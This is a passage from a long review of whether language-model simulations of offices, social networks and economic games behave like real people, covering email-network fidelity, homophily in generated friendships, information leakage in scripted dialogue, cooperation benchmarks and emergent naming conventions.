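Written rules can also diverge from daily practice. In an influential 1977 paper, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations adopt many of their offices and procedures because outsiders expect a respectable organization to have them. Following every procedure exactly would interfere with the work, so organizations keep the rules on paper, let staff do what the work requires, and avoid looking closely at the difference. The kitchen firm, for example, might have copied its receipt rule from an accountant's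 template and then paid a third of its claims without receipts. A new bookkeeper would have to learn the rule from the handbook and the practice from colleagues. A testbed where rule and practice always match doesn't test whether an agent can do the same.

### Simulated email and real email

*Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (Miao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed comparison of a simulated organization with real ones, using two email archives. One holds about 34,000 messages among 149 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The other holds 165,000 messages that 1,104 people sent over ten years to the mailing lists of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet.

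The researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, play each person in the archive, and gave it some of that person's recent email. Every three simulated hours, the program asked each simulated person whether to reply to a message, start a new exchange or do nothing. A run lasted eight days, and the researchers averaged the results over four starting dates. They did this first stage on Enron alone.

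They needed a standard for what counts as a bad simulation, so they also scrambled the real network. Scrambling leaves each person with the same number of contacts but changes who the contacts are, and it shuffles the times of the messages. A simulation that captures anything about the organization ought to beat it. On two measures, the simulated staff did worse:

| What each simulated person received | Error in reciprocity | Error in neighborhood overlap |
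|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the scrambled network) | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| A role and one day of email | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| A role and 32 days of email | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| The same, with a detailed professional profile | 0.44 | 0.55 |

Reciprocity is the share of links that run in both directions. Neighborhood overlap measures how much the set of people someone deals with stays the same from one day to the next. Both range from 0 to 1, so errors of about 0.5 are very large. Adding information made both worse, although it improved some other measures, such as how many people each employee contacted in a day.

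The problem was that the simulated staff stopped starting new exchanges, so the number of messages dwindled over the run. Miao and colleagues argue that earlier simulations hid this weakness by keeping the staff busy with an assigned task or a feed of new posts. Testbeds in which colleagues only answer the tested agent hide it too. They may work well enough for testing an agent on a single expense claim, but they can't show how it copes in an office where work also goes on without it.

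To keep activity in the office from collapsing, the researchers had a tenth of the staff send the messages they had sent in reality. These event triggers stand in for the meetings and deadlines that prompt real people to write. This prevented the collapse, but the rest of the staff now wrote too much. The researchers suspect that training models to be as helpful as possible makes them reply to almost everything.

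### When people check their mail

The researchers therefore changed the timing of each simulated person's turns, using a Hawkes process. This is a statistical model of events that make further events more likely for a while, and seismologists use it for aftershocks. In the version for email, the rate at which a person becomes active at time *t* is

*λ*(*t*) = *μ*(*t*) + Σ *αβ* e^(−*β*(*t* − *t*ₖ))

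Here *μ*(*t*) is the person's usual rate at that hour of the week, and the sum runs over the earlier times *t*ₖ at which the person was active. Each burst of activity immediately raises the rate by *αβ*, and *β* sets how fast the effect fades. The general formula also lets one person's activity raise another's rate, but the researchers left that part out so that the language model would determine whom each person answers.

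Suppose the kitchen firm's bookkeeper normally turns to email 0.5 times an hour on a Tuesday morning, with *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 2 per hour. Just after the bookkeeper sends a message, the rate is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 per hour. Half an hour later it is 0.5 + 0.37 = 0.87, and two hours after the message it is about 0.52. Over a week, this produces clusters of messages, mostly in working hours, with quiet periods between them.

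With the event triggers in place, switching from the three-hour schedule to this timing reduced the error in reciprocity from 0.31 to 0.11, in neighborhood overlap from 0.17 to 0.06, and in the ratio of weekend to weekday activity from 0.55 to 0.05. Letting the language model choose when to check its mailbox next helped less, and the daily rhythm was still quite inaccurate.

This is a large improvement, but both repairs rely on real data that an invented company doesn't have. The triggers are real messages, and the researchers fitted the Hawkes process to each person's real history. Miao and colleagues suggest that a builder could make up plausible triggering events, but these would again reflect how a generator portrays office life. A Hawkes process without any language model had a smaller error in reciprocity, at 0.09 against 0.11 on Enron and 0.13 against 0.19 on the IETF archive. The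 language models did better on short sequences, such as two people writing back and forth within a day. They seem much more useful for deciding who answers whom than for deciding how busy an office is.

There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on the exact figures. First, GPT-4o-mini was a cheap model even in 2024, and current models may be quicker to start conversations, or even quicker to answer them. Second, Enron is an odd standard because, as Josephs and colleagues point out, its archive covers 158 people, most of them in upper management, at a dysfunctional company heading for collapse. The IETF archive shows that the repaired simulation is not specific to Enron, but it comes from a technical community on public mailing lists, not an office.

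LEGION, the testbed for investigating break-ins, avoids both the collapse and the flood because a random engine decides who writes to whom. But its fixed departmental shares of mail do not by themselves give anyone regular correspondents. That could matter because an email to an unfamiliar colleague may be a clue for an investigator.

### Realistic sales figures

Some builders of invented companies compare them with real data, but mostly with data about customers and transactions. *SynthCorp* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that creates a company's databases and documents by simulating business events. One of its companies is a bank with the same database layout as a real Czech bank. The system never used the real bank's roughly one million transactions. Weekends account for 28.3 percent of the simulated transactions and 29.1 percent of the real ones, but the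 busiest fifth of accounts make 29 percent of the simulated transactions and 37 percent of the real ones. In the simulated coffee businesses, the busiest fifth of customers account for 29 to 34 percent of activity, compared with 73 percent in real purchases of consumer goods, although coffee may differ from groceries.

Zhang and colleagues explain that the generated program picks some customers more often than others and varies volume by day of the week only when the request mentions these patterns. Otherwise, it picks customers evenly and draws each day's volume from a fixed range. A builder therefore has to know which features of real business matter in order to request them.

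They also argue that these differences hardly matter for their purpose, which is to test whether an agent can find the right table among outdated copies and apply a rule buried in a memo. That seems right, but the same evenness would be a serious fault in a test of whether an agent neglects small customers in favor of large ones.

*Generating a Consistent Enterprise with Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Zavida et al., 2026) presents a commercial generator whose 23 test companies average 99.1 out of 100 for realism, up from 60.3 before the realism features were added. The generator takes its statistics from a table of targets, such as the mix of urgent and routine support tickets, and the finished companies are scored against the same table. Three of the thirteen targets are estimates for which the builders found no source. The score therefore mostly shows that the program works as designed, not that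 its companies resemble real ones. The builders also scored companies made from a random seed they had not used in development, and the worst of these got 91. This guards against tuning the generator to a few particular companies, but the targets were the same. None of the 28 checks measures which employees talk to each other.

*Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?* (2026) presents its simulator, TaskWeave, as a controlled way to study how work unfolds over long periods, and explicitly not as a digital twin of a particular company.

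### Who befriends whom

In a simulated community, the structure that matters most may be friendship. Real friendships show homophily, the tendency of people to form ties with others who are like them, so a realistic simulation needs some of it. Researchers measure it with the same-group ratio, which divides the share of ties within a group by the share that chance alone would produce:

same-group ratio = (observed share of same-group ties) ÷ Σ (*n*₉/*n*) × ((*n*₉ − 1)/(*n* − 1))

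where *n* is the number of people, *n*₉ is the number in a given group, and the sum runs over all groups. Take 25 Democrats and 25 Republicans. Each person has 24 fellow party members among the 49 others, so the chance share is 24/49, or 0.49. If 80 percent of ties are within a party, the ratio is 0.80/0.49 = 1.63. It can't go above 2.04, the value when no tie crosses party lines.

*LLMs Generate Structurally Realistic Social Networks But Overestimate Political Homophily* (Chang, Chaszczewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports an early study in which language models formed friendships among 50 invented Americans, each described by gender, age, race, religion and party. The study compared the results with eight real friendship networks, including networks of physicians, students and prisoners. The most realistic networks came from GPT-3.5 Turbo when it chose friends for one persona at a time. They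 matched the real ones fairly well in number of ties, clustering and how many people were connected at all, but varied less from one another than real networks do. When the model wrote the whole network at once, the results were much less realistic.

Politics influenced the simulated friendships far too much. When the model chose friends for one persona at a time, the same-group ratio was 1.85, or 1.69 if the model could also see who was already friends with whom. The ratio for real Twitter users is 1.40. In the example with 25 people on each side, these ratios would mean that 91, 83 and 69 percent of ties, respectively, stay within a party. The gap between simulated and real friendships is probably larger than these figures suggest, because the Twitter figure comes from people who follow politicians, and they may be unusually partisan in choosing contacts. With two larger models, GPT-4o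 and Llama 3.1 70B, no friendships crossed party lines. Race and religion, however, seemed to influence simulated friendships less than real ones.

The structure of an invented social network depends partly on how the researcher prompts the model. In *When Do LLMs Generate Realistic Social Networks?*, Kilaru, Manikyala and colleagues (2026) used three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to generate 192 networks from the same 50 personas. Friendships usually sorted most strongly by politics when the model chose friends for one persona at a time, and also when it revised the network over several rounds. When it wrote the whole network at once, they usually sorted most strongly by age. A researcher who had tried only one method would therefore have reported sorting by party or by age, depending on the method.

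The switch may look bigger than it is, because the highest possible ratio differs by trait. When the model wrote whole networks, the political ratio was still 1.61, so about 79 percent of ties stayed within a party. Kilaru and colleagues also tried the prompt in Hindi, with the same 50 personas still set in the United States, and the ratio for religion rose as high as 1.74.

The generated networks were also too cliquish. Their clustering coefficient, which measures how often a person's friends are friends with each other, was 0.61, compared with 0.45 in real networks and 0.19 in a random network with the same number of ties. The generated networks are therefore closer to real ones than random networks are, which makes their biases easy to miss.

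Both studies are about friends chosen from short demographic descriptions, so they don't show how a generator would connect colleagues whose personas list a job and a department. There is also no real network among these 50 personas to compare with. But the bias could easily distort a test that takes place in an online community. An agent moderating arguments there would face two camps with hardly any friendships between them, and might do worse than it would among real users, or just differently.

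### The author who knows everything

A real sales manager doesn't know what the bookkeeper has privately decided, but a model that writes both sides of their conversation has both sets of instructions. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) measured how much difference this makes. In one version, a single model saw both characters' private goals and wrote the whole conversation as a script. In the other, two separate models each played one character and saw only that character's information. The study ran both versions with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, using 90 scenarios from Sotopia, the platform that TheAgentCompany uses for its simulated colleagues.

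In one kind of scenario, a buyer and a seller haggle over a secondhand item, each with a private target price. The scripted characters reached a deal in 94 percent of conversations, compared with 30 percent for the separate models. In another, two strangers at a party try to find out whether they have a friend in common. On average, the scripted strangers first mentioned the mutual friend's name 13 percent of the way through the conversation, compared with 39 percent for the separate models. In one script, a guest makes small talk and then asks whether the other knows Jacob, who is the mutual friend.

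Zhou and colleagues added a third version, in which separate models played the characters but could read each other's goals and secrets. In the search for a mutual friend, these models did about as well as the script, so hidden information accounts for most of the difference in that task. In haggling they did clearly worse than the script, so a single model writing both characters apparently also steers them toward agreement, whatever they know.

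Human judges found the scripted conversations more natural, partly, it seems, because the separate models were long-winded. A check of face validity would therefore have favored the version in which characters know things they could not know. Training GPT-3.5 on scripted conversations raised its rate of deals from 30 to 93 percent when it later played one character at a time, but barely helped it find the mutual friend. The training made it more agreeable, but it no longer had access to the other character's information, which had made the friend easy to find in the scripted conversations.

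These results don't show how often people would reach a deal in the same situations, so neither 94 nor 30 percent can be treated as the correct rate. The models are also old, and newer ones may well bargain better. The advantage of seeing both sides' private information is less likely to disappear, since it comes from the setup and not from a lack of skill. Researchers don't always report which setup they used. Zhou and colleagues had to read the program code of a famous 2023 simulation, in which language models play the residents of a small town, to discover that an early version generated its conversations as scripts.

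Some later work keeps each agent's information separate. In *Echoing* (2025), which includes models up to GPT-5, each agent has its own history, tools and objective, and none can see another's. *Echoing* examines a different fault, the failure of agents to keep to their assigned identities when they talk to each other.

Other builders choose a single author on purpose. In *WinSyn*, Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) generate the email of projects that last several months and involve up to 25 employees. They decided against letting simulated employees pursue their own goals because such conversations wander and leave no reliable answer key. Instead, the generator plans the company first, then its projects, their tasks and a diary of each day's work, and writes the emails last. Even so, project descriptions sometimes mentioned things that had not happened yet, and the builders had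 to add checks to remove them. Information leaked in the scripts too, but there it came from what another person knew rather than from later events.

The plan also makes the company easier to understand than most, because Sutradhar and colleagues require a recorded explanation whenever a later document reverses an earlier decision. They acknowledge that this leaves out part of how real offices work, where much of the context exists only in people's heads or in unrecorded conversations, and an unanswered email can mean something. Their system does not explicitly reproduce such implied meanings or statistical patterns such as reply times.

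Leaked knowledge gives the agent being tested a hint. If one model writes the expense rule, the right answer and the sales manager's message, the message may well mention that the dinner cost 480 dollars and that only the card slip is attached. These are the facts the agent needs, and the acceptance check for AutoBuddy-Bench requires requests to contain them. Including them is fair to the agent, but a real manager might write only "dinner claim attached, thanks", and the agent would have to notice the problem itself.

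### What nobody has compared

No one appears to have measured whether invented companies break their own rules as often as real ones do. A researcher could test this without much difficulty by asking a generator a hundred times for an expense policy and a year of claims, counting the paid claims that violate the policy, and comparing the result with the findings of real audits. If generators nearly always produce companies that follow their own rules, agents that look reliable in those simulations may never have encountered a written rule that people ignore in practice.

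Researchers also haven't measured how knowledge spreads. Zhou and colleagues studied pairs of people, and Miao and colleagues studied who wrote to whom, but neither group followed a fact, such as a change to the expense rule, through an organization to see who hears of it late or never. No published study compares whom simulated and real employees ask for advice, as opposed to whom they report to.

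Rank would be easier to study. At Microsoft, the emails senior people send are more often part of a two-way exchange than the emails they receive. OfficeTown's builders could look for the same pattern in their simulated staff's message logs.

For other features, no human records are available for comparison. Email archives don't include corridor conversations, and the Enron and Microsoft data predate the use of AI agents as staff, so they cannot show how people treat an AI colleague, such as whether they send it the claims they expect the bookkeeper to refuse. Studying this would require records from offices where agents already work, and companies have the same reasons to keep those private as any other mail.

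## Do simulated groups behave like human groups?

Companies keep their records private, but researchers have run the same few laboratory games with people for decades and published the results. Anyone can give language models the same rules and compare their play with these human anchors, the published results that a simulation ought to match. Games are far simpler than offices, so if simulated people can't share a pot of money the way real people do, there is little reason to trust a simulation of office politics.

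### Three games and what people do in them

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. A common version has these payoffs:

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 points | 0 points |
| You defect | 5 points | 1 point |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player earns more by defecting whatever the other player does, but if both defect, each gets 1 point instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated. In the repeated version, the same pair plays ten rounds, so a player can respond to a defection by defecting in a later round. People cooperate in about 20 to 50 percent of rounds, depending on the experiment, and they cooperate less as the game goes on.

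In the public goods game, four players each receive 20 points per round and decide how many to put into a common pot. Each point in the pot pays every player 0.4 points, so a player who gives a point loses 0.6, while the group receives 1.6. If everyone gives everything, each player ends the round with 32 points, but a player who gives nothing while the other three give everything ends with 44. People typically give about half at first and only about 15 percent by the tenth round. In a second version, players can spend points after each round to punish each other, with each point spent removing 3 from the player punished. This option kept contributions high in a well-known experiment by economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter.

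In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about points would accept any offer above zero. People offer about 40 points on average and reject about 16 percent of offers.

### Right at the start, wrong at the end

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve language models on these games and several others, using a test suite called SILICA. The results cover 9,115 runs. All twelve are open-weight models, which anyone can download, and are small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. In the repeated games, most models played 30 runs under the standard rules and 10 under each variation.

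SILICA uses equivalence tests to check whether models behave like people, because an ordinary significance test can miss a difference when there are too few runs. A model passes only if the whole 90 percent confidence interval for its average lies within a set margin of the human figure. Bin Tareaf published the margins before the first run. For the public goods game the margin is 10 percentage points, so the interval for a model's first-round contribution has to lie between 40 and 60 percent. For the prisoner's dilemma, SILICA only checks whether a model's cooperation rate falls in the human range.

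| Behavior | People | Models that match |
|---|---|---|
| First-round contribution to the pot | About 50 percent | 8 of 11 |
| Last-round contribution to the pot | About 15 percent | 0 of 11 |
| Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | 20 to 50 percent of rounds | 0 of 12 |
| Offer in the ultimatum game | 40 of 100 points | 1 of 12 |

Eleven of the twelve models completed enough public-goods runs to count. Seven of them gave more in the last round than in the first, three didn't change, and one, Qwen3-32B, fell from 15 percent, which is where people usually finish, to zero. In the prisoner's dilemma, ten models cooperated in at least 73 percent of rounds and the other two in 7 percent or less.

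Even the first-round match is weaker evidence of human-like behavior than it seems. Two of the eight successful models gave half in every run. Half is an obvious choice, so a player can make it without resembling a person in any other way.

The bargaining results were erratic too. Average offers ranged from 20 to 60 points across models, so one model regularly gave away more than it kept. When responders faced a fixed schedule of offers from 10 to 50 points, two models rejected nearly all of them and another accepted every one. A group mixing both kinds could have an average rejection rate similar to that of humans, even though none of its members would be basing decisions on the size of the offer.

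### Punishment that backfires

The option to punish helps human groups, but it lowered last-round contributions in four of the nine models for which Bin Tareaf could make the comparison, by as much as 53 percent of the endowment. Most models punished often, in a median of 97 percent of runs. Two never punished, and their contributions didn't change.

Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent most on punishment (a rank correlation of −0.84 across eleven models). Bin Tareaf concludes that simulated players react to punishment in the opposite way from people. That is plausible, but the correlation would also appear if falling contributions provoked more punishment. Whom the players punish also matters. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran a similar game with an older family of open models. Punishment did little to raise contributions, and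 players aimed it at contributors, who then had a good reason to stop giving.

This is a serious problem for simulations that researchers use to test rules. Someone deciding whether a community should let its members fine each other could conclude that fines would help when they would actually do harm, or the reverse.

### A simple rule does better

SILICA also includes players that follow fixed rules instead of using a language model. One of them, the conditional cooperator, gives more when others do. In groups of these players, contributions started at 48 percent of the endowment and fell to 7 percent, much as they do in human groups.

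Such a rule can make contributions decline even if nobody in the group decides to ruin the project. For example, if each player gives four-fifths of what the others gave on average in the previous round, a group that starts at 48 percent falls to 38 percent in the second round and about 6 percent in the tenth.

The comparison is a little unfair to the language models, because economists derived the conditional cooperator from human behavior in this sort of game. A good fit also doesn't prove that people follow the rule, since different rules can produce the same behavior. Another simple player, which learns to repeat actions that have been rewarded, cooperated in 42 percent of prisoner's dilemma rounds, within the human range, but its public-goods contributions barely declined. Still, the conditional cooperator's success shows that the setup allows a human-like decline.

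The largest model in Teo's experiments seems able to give more when others give more, but it doesn't seem to do so in repeated play. When asked what it would give if the others gave a certain amount, it raised its answer with theirs about as steeply as people do. But in the repeated game, contributions rose slightly on average at every model size, while those of human players fell by 0.91 points a round. Teo suggests that a model recognizes the type of game and keeps to a level of cooperation that it associates with that type.

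### Changes of content and changes of form

Describing a simulated player as selfish should make that player cooperate less, but rewriting the same persona as a bulleted list shouldn't affect the result. SILICA distinguishes these changes of content from changes of form. Changes of content, which included new personas, moral language and shorter memory, significantly altered behavior in 56 of 111 comparisons, compared with 8 of 71 for changes of form.

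Most of the sensitivity is to changes that could reasonably matter, but some superficial changes also have large effects. Reversing the order of the two actions lowered cooperation by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B, from 85 percent to about 27, and by 40 points in Llama 3.1. Formatting the persona as a table raised one model's public-goods contributions by 21 points. Some changes that count as content would also seem like technical details to most researchers. For example, telling Qwen3-8B to reason step by step before answering cut its cooperation by 99 points.

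Ju, Williams and colleagues (2024) found in *Sense and Sensitivity* that minor rewording of the prompt, or even extra blank space in it, could shift simulated opinions in a social network.

The effect of option order matters differently for the two inferences. If a simulated sales manager withdraws a claim only because "withdraw" came first in a list, the simulation misrepresents sales managers. But if the tested agent approves a claim because "approve" came first, that is a real fact about the agent, which its developer should want to know.

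### Do larger models do better?

SILICA's models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and Bin Tareaf says that the results do not establish how frontier models behave. The same limitation applies to *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026), which tested five small open models. When opponents were shuffled, people cooperated 28.5 percent of the time, while several of the models cooperated more than 80 percent of the time. Nobody appears to have run SILICA's full set of tests on frontier models, but other experiments cover parts of it.

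The broadest study, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), covers 25 models and 38 games. Cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 percent of the time, which is within the human range that every SILICA model fell outside. But the most capable models played only once in each condition, and only against scripted opponents, some of which always defect. Their average cooperation rates therefore depend partly on the choice of opponents and don't show how a group of such models would behave.

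The last round is more revealing because nobody can retaliate after it. People still cooperate in it about 10 to 20 percent of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so 57 percent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in most rounds up to the ninth but never in the tenth. Greater capability therefore hasn't made the models converge on human behavior. Results also change between versions. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50 percent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent in GPT-5 Nano. A testbed's simulated staff could become much less cooperative if its builders switched to a newer model.

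Commercial models can be as sensitive to presentation as SILICA's. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, gave two copies of GPT-5.2 the same strategic persona in either a plain or a more descriptive format. Cooperation was 98.2 percent with the plain format and 23.0 percent with the descriptive one. The choice of format changed cooperation by up to 78 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 8 for DeepSeek V3.2. Part of the effect could be a response to content, since a descriptive persona may imply things that a plain one doesn't.

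Ye and colleagues also measured how interaction between models affects this sensitivity. The change of format moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 points on average against scripted opponents, compared with 75 when two copies played each other, presumably because each copy reacted to the other's defections. Interaction also increased the effect in two other models but reduced it in DeepSeek. Researchers therefore can't tell how stable a simulated group will be by checking its members one at a time.

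*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether commercial models respond to the stakes in a game where six players start with 40 units each and contribute to a common fund over ten rounds. If the fund misses its target of 120 units, or 20 per player, a disaster wipes out everyone's remaining units with a known probability. At a 10 percent risk, players keep 36 units each on average if nobody contributes, and 20 if everyone contributes an equal share. Human groups reach the target mostly when the risk is high.

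Four of the five models contributed about an equal share at every risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero and contributing had no benefit. The original instructions said that the group "must" reach the target and hinted at equal shares, but removing the hints and loaded wording made little difference. Explicitly stating that only the player's own payoff mattered reduced most of the pointless contributions. With that statement, GPT-5.6 Luna gave little at low risk and its full share at high risk, but none of the other models adjusted to risk in this way.

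In separate questions, several models correctly identified which strategy had the higher payoff at a given risk, but they kept contributing the same amount in the game. A quiz about human behavior or a firm's rules is therefore a weak check on how a model will act in the game.

### The right total from the wrong people

Some simulated groups resemble human groups in their overall behavior. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, recreated a large experiment in which each person played the prisoner's dilemma with several neighbors at once. They tried nine open-weight models in a grid of 625 players, most with four neighbors, and chose a version of Llama 4 because its overall cooperation came closest to the human level. Its cooperation fell early and then leveled off, as it had among people.

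People varied much more in how often they cooperated than the simulated players, who were nearly all alike. In the grid, people cooperated in 37 percent of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17 points between individuals. Some cooperated much of the time and others hardly ever did. Simulated players cooperated in 29 percent of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 7 points.

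Another experiment used an irregular network, in which some players had many more neighbors than others. Llama 4 matched the variety among people less well there than a crude statistical model in which every player cooperates at random with the same fixed probability.

The simulated players also reacted to their neighbors differently than people did. In the grid, after a round in which they defected, they responded to cooperative neighbors in the opposite way from people. Replacing a fifth of the simulated players with ones that chose at random brought the results closer to the human ones in some respects but didn't correct these reactions. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues conclude that this kind of simulation might help forecast a total under conditions close to the original experiment, but is a poor guide to how people would respond to an intervention.

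### Does a better description help?

Builders often try to make simulated people more realistic by describing them in more detail. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*. Their benchmark, HumanStudy-Bench, recreates 12 published studies of human judgment, strategic games and social behavior, and scores 45 findings that later research on people supports. They ran ten models under four designs, with 6,588 simulated participants in each combination.

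Where the human study found an effect, half of the simulated results showed either no effect or one in the opposite direction. Among the comparable effects in the same direction, 54 percent were less than half or more than twice the size of the human effect. These failures are more surprising because many of the experiments are famous and descriptions of them were probably in the models' training data.

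The four designs form a ladder, each adding something to the one before:

| What the model receives | Average change in agreement with people |
|---|---|
| The task alone | Starting point |
| An instruction to act as a human participant | Slightly lower |
| Age, gender, occupation and similar facts | Up by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| A life story and personality | About zero |

Life stories noticeably improved agreement on 15 findings and worsened it on 11, which the average doesn't show. A rich backstory may make a simulated bookkeeper more convincing to read, but it doesn't necessarily make the bookkeeper's decisions more accurate.

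A well-chosen fact about a person can improve a simulation far more than a life story. In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built profiles from the records of people who had played public goods games, then simulated 250 other games with new players and new rules. They scored how well the simulated group earnings matched the human ones, on a scale where 0 is no better than an uninformed guess and 100 is as close as a second sample of people would come. The simulation scored −1.0 without a profile and between −8.7 and 18.6 with ready-made personas from three general collections.

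The score rose to 65.5 with a profile containing only how sharply a person had cut contributions after others gave too little or behaved badly. This is close to the reaction that makes the conditional cooperator's contributions decline, a reaction most of SILICA's models lack. Adding every other feature the researchers could extract did not clearly improve the score, which was then 62.5.

This is the best evidence that the failures in these games can be repaired, but the repair requires records of real people in a similar situation. When Na and colleagues used profiles from one type of game to simulate another, the predictions were sometimes worse than with no profile. An invented company has no real employees whose past behavior could supply the missing feature, and people's behavior in a game about contributions may not show how they would behave over expense claims.

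### What a group total can hide

These experiments greatly weaken a common way of validating a simulation, which is to show that its overall result resembles a human one. The match may hold only at the start, as in SILICA's first rounds. It may also come from selection, because a researcher who tries nine models and keeps the one whose total is closest to the human total can't then use that total to validate the model. Na and colleagues add that results pooled over many versions of a game can look right even if the simulation gets the individual versions wrong.

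Suppose each of the kitchen firm's twelve employees files six claims a quarter. In the real firm, four employees leave the receipt out of half their claims and the other eight never do. In the simulated firm, every employee leaves out one receipt. Both firms produce 12 incomplete claims out of 72, so the simulation passes a check on the total. But no simulated employee repeatedly leaves out receipts, so the developer of an agent tested there can't learn whether it would notice someone who did.

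The total also doesn't show how employees react when the agent refuses a claim. Some real employees might complain to the owner or start splitting their dinners into claims below 200 dollars. A researcher would need to compare how real and simulated employees respond to the same refusal, which is much harder than counting the claims that lack a receipt.

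## Where do the norms of a simulated society come from?

Simulated groups often end up with shared norms, which are unwritten expectations about how their members behave. A norm such as the kitchen firm's habit of excusing managers from the receipt rule may come from the prompt (for instance, a sentence describing the staff as respectful of rank), from the model's training text, or from the staff's interactions with each other. A researcher cannot distinguish these sources by counting the claims paid, but can change the simulation and see whether the norm persists.

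| Possible source | What to change | What would point to this source |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Delete the sentence about rank, or reverse it | The norm disappears or reverses |
| The training text | Ask one bookkeeper with no past dealings, or make the familiar behavior costly | The norm is there from the start, and persists when it no longer makes sense |
| Interaction | Run the firm many times, or add a few employees who always insist on receipts | Different runs end with different norms, and the newcomers can change them |

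The sources can also combine. A slight preference learned from the training text might not show in one simulated bookkeeper's first decision but still determine what the whole office does six months later.

### Agreeing on a name

Researchers have debated this question most in relation to the naming game. A program repeatedly draws two players at random from a group, and each picks a name from a list without seeing the other's choice. They gain points if the names match and lose points if they don't. No player sees the whole group, and no name is better than any other. If everyone still ends up using the same name, the group has formed a convention, a norm whose alternatives would have worked equally well, like driving on the left. Groups of people do form conventions in this game.

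Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 copies of a language model play a naming game with ten letters as the names. Agents gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Each agent could see its own last five interactions, and the prompt did not mention that it belonged to a group. With all four models tested, the groups eventually agreed on a single letter. Groups as large as 200 did too.

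The choice of letter sometimes came directly from training. When agents could use the whole alphabet, the groups always settled on A, because single agents overwhelmingly picked A before interacting with others. With ten letters that did not include A, single agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 2 had no detectable preference, but groups of them still settled on some letters more often than others.

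To find out why, Flint Ashery and colleagues reduced the list to Q and M. Agents based on Llama 3.1 began almost evenly, choosing M 51 percent of the time, but they responded differently to mirror-image histories. After an agent had played M while its partner played Q, then Q while its partner played M, it chose M next in 85 percent of cases. With the letters swapped, it chose Q in only 45 percent. By the third interaction, agents were choosing M 56 percent of the time, and M's lead then kept growing because agents encountered M more often and succeeded with it more often.

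Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias that emerges from interaction. That fairly describes how the bias appears, but the agents' uneven reaction to mirror-image histories must come from the model's training. A common check, which tests agents before they have any history, can miss this kind of bias. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), a study of the naming game on small networks, had 2,000 agents without memories choose among its ten letters and found that their choices were close to uniform. This rules out a strong initial favorite, but not a preference that appears only once agents have a history.

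The study also tested how firmly a convention holds by adding agents that always play the other letter. In similar experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25 percent was enough to convert everyone else. Among the models, the minority needed ranged from 2 to 67 percent, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with.

### Recall or negotiation?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that this result cannot be distinguished from recall of training data. Decades of papers describe how players in such games come to agree, and the models were probably trained on many of them. An agent that matches its partner might be adapting to it or reproducing behavior described in those papers, and the outcome would be the same.

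To support this, Barrie and Törnberg gave the game's rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what the setup resembled. Most recognized a coordination game and identified repeating the name as the best move after a match. Fewer, though still many, correctly predicted how the whole group would end up. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the game with odd symbols would help, since its structure would still be recognizable. A convincing test would need a game that could not have appeared in any model's training data but still corresponded to something people do.

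They also object that the program itself makes agreement likely, because it narrows an agent's options to the matching name after a success. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli answer that this rule is a standard part of the game and can even hinder agreement across a group. If twelve pairs each agreed on a name and then stuck to it, the group could be left with several names and no convention.

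Their reply on recall rests on the same point. They asked models whether they were playing against one person or a whole population, and every answer was one person. The advice the models could recall, to repeat whatever worked, is therefore advice for a pair, and following it rigidly would prevent the whole group from agreeing. No published result specifies which letter should win, either. A group following a remembered script should also keep its convention, but committed minorities overturned conventions, and some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned theirs without any such minority.

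Each side seems partly right. The models may well have learned from their training text to repeat a name that worked and drop one that failed. But very simple programs that follow a similar rule also reach agreement without any training text, so the group's agreement still has to come about through interaction. Barrie and Törnberg's objection therefore counts strongly against the claim that the models worked out for themselves how to coordinate, but only weakly against the claim that a group's convention depends on its history.

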